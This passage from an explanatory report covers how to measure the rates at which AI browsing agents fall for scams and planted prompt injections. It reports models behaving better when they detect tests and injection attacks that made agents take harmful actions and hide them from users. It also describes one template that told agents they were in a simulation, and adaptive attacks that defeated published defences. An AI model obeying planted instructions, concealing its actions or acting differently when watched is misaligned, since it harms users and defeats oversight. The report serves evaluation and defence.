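Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to identify as tests, which matters because a model may behave unusually well when it detects a test. An AI detector correctly labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

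Replaying a browsing task is harder because the new agent may click on something the old one didn't. Williams and colleagues had the same problem with coding agents and used another model to simulate the missing responses from software tools. With enough context, the simulations were good enough that a detector did no better than chance at telling them from real sessions. Nobody knows whether this would work as well for a scam site that changes with each visitor.

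Even perfect replays would contain few scams. At a rate of one scam per 10,000 tasks, a million replayed tasks would include about 100. If the agent fell for none of them, the result would support an upper bound of only 3% on its failure rate per scam. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million tasks probably wouldn't appear at all.

### Testing rare cases more often

Testers can include more of the rare cases and then correct for having done so:

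**overall failure rate = sum over hazard types of (share of real encounters × failure rate in tests)**

Suppose fake bank logins make up 1% of the scams that agents meet, and an agent falls for 10% of them. A test of 1,000 scams in realistic proportions would include only ten fake logins, and the agent would have a 35% chance of resisting them all. If half of the 1,000 scams were fake logins, the agent would fail on about 50 of them. Multiplying the 10% failure rate by the 1% of real scams that are fake logins gives their contribution to the overall failure rate, 0.1 percentage points.

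Kim and colleagues automated this approach with a program that learns which inputs cause failures and tests those more often. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing for the same precision. But the researchers knew exactly how often each input should occur, because they had generated them all. On the web, the frequency of each kind of scam is uncertain. If fake logins made up 10% of scams instead of 1%, they would contribute ten times as much to the overall failure rate.

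Making the model itself fail more often can also help. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to produce less safe versions, then used the known differences between the versions to correct the failure rates. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial agents usually lack.

The same study shows why one run per test case isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

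### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a few hundred test cases from the same mixture that the model will meet after release.
2. Estimate the probability p that the model fails on each case, for example by running it many times.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest scores tend to lie on a straight line when plotted as in the next step.
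4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of cases that score at least as high, and fit a line.
5. Extend the line to one case in n, where n is the number of cases expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose a browsing agent fails 0.1% of the time on the riskiest one in 100 scam pages and 1% of the time on the riskiest one in 1,000. If this trend continues, it will fail about 5% of the time on the riskiest one in 10,000 and 26% on the riskiest one in a million. A test of 1,000 pages with one run on each would probably show no failures, but an agent in a large service would eventually encounter a page that fools it about a quarter of the time.

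To validate the method, the researchers forecast how likely Claude models were to produce instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

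A later test was less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One likely reason is that a small test set can lack a rare kind of prompt that appears after release. A browsing agent could similarly meet a new type of scam, and extrapolating from old scams cannot predict how it will respond.

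### Watching deployed agents

A service that encounters 100 scams a day gathers 300 real encounters in three days, but failures are hard to notice. If reviewers catch only half of them, 300 encounters without a detected failure support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, rather than the 1% that would apply if reviewers caught every failure.

Developers can improve detection by rechecking old logs. Safe Browsing's coverage of the *ReDence* scam sites doubled within a week, so a second check a week later would find scams the first missed. User complaints are a weaker signal, because many people won't know that anything went wrong.

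Developers can also use live data to update a forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability seen so far and using it to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. That would give a developer some warning before a rare failure, if the mix of hazards stayed roughly the same.

### Attackers can change the rate

The mixture of hazards will probably change because attackers respond to agents, and this is the main objection to treating any base rate as constant. An attacker's income depends on how many agents visit a page, how many comply and how much each one pays. At the fake ALDI shop's price of $86.53, 1,000 visits from agents that fall for 1% of scams would bring in about $870. If agent traffic grew eightfold, the same page would earn about $6,900, and scams that weren't worth building would become profitable.

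Google expects attacks to increase for similar reasons. Planted instructions used to be hard to write, and AI systems often couldn't carry them out reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use agents of their own to lower their costs.

Ordinary businesses have an incentive too. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* cites controlled studies in which interface choices raised consent or sign-up rates. A shop that keeps whichever checkout page sells the most insurance could unintentionally end up with a design that works especially well on agents.

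Attackers also choose what to publish. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

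A rate of 0.5% understates the risk from published attacks, because attackers would publish only the attempts that work. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The first users to encounter a page containing one of these attacks would therefore face a risk closer to 50% than to 0.5%.

Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks often fail when attackers adapt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. Sometimes the list is also out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence tested against that attack would have looked effective.

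### One model, thousands of identical failures

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so their failures don't average out as the number of agents grows (*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, 2026).

Suppose each scam campaign reaches 1,000 agents, and one campaign in 100 fools every copy of the model. The average is ten failures per campaign, but 99 in 100 campaigns cause none. A developer who watched 50 campaigns would have a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 50,000 encounters. The independent trials are the 50 campaigns, so the rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6%, rather than the 0.006% it would give if all 50,000 encounters were independent.

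A few companies supply most of the models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. Meta's Muse accounts for more than half of the browsing-agent traffic in HUMAN Security's data.

Using several companies' models helps less than it might seem, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated financial markets, where the errors of strong models from different companies were more alike than those of weak models from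 the same company. That result may not carry over to web browsing.

### If malicious injections kept rising

Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections over three months. If that rate continued, the number would about triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0) and grow about ninefold in two years.

In the million-task scenario, agents load two or three pages a day that contain instructions to take data or run destructive commands. After a year of such growth, they would load about eight a day, or about 60 if traffic also grew eightfold. More persuasive instructions could cause many more failures even if the number of pages stayed the same.

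This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it extends a single three-month change and the scan of HTTP headers from September 2026 showed no comparable rise.

### What base rates and worst-case tests are good for

A changing base rate can still help developers decide what to work on first. Malicious ads are now roughly 2,000 times as common as planted instructions. If all planted instructions increased ninefold in two years and malicious ads stayed level, the ads would still be about 200 times as common. At that pace, a six-month-old estimate of planted instructions would be too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often agents meet scams.

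Researchers can keep the rates current by repeating a crawl once or twice a year. They need to test susceptibility more often, after each new model and each new kind of attack. The organisers of the injection competition already do this, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Base rates can't show how bad a deliberate attack could be, so developers also need worst-case tests. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more help than they would normally have, including the whole conversation before the attack and the exact action to aim for. They therefore call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. A better attacker might still exceed those rates by finding something the study's attackers missed or by spreading an attack over several turns.

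The two kinds of test measure different things, and a developer can use both. Suppose ordinary scams cause one wrongful payment a day, and a worst-case test finds a page that fools half of all copies of an agent. If that page reached 1,000 copies, it would cause 500 wrongful payments, more than ordinary scams cause in a year. Lowering the everyday failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would prevent none of those 500 payments, but a limit on payments to new shops would prevent nearly all of them.
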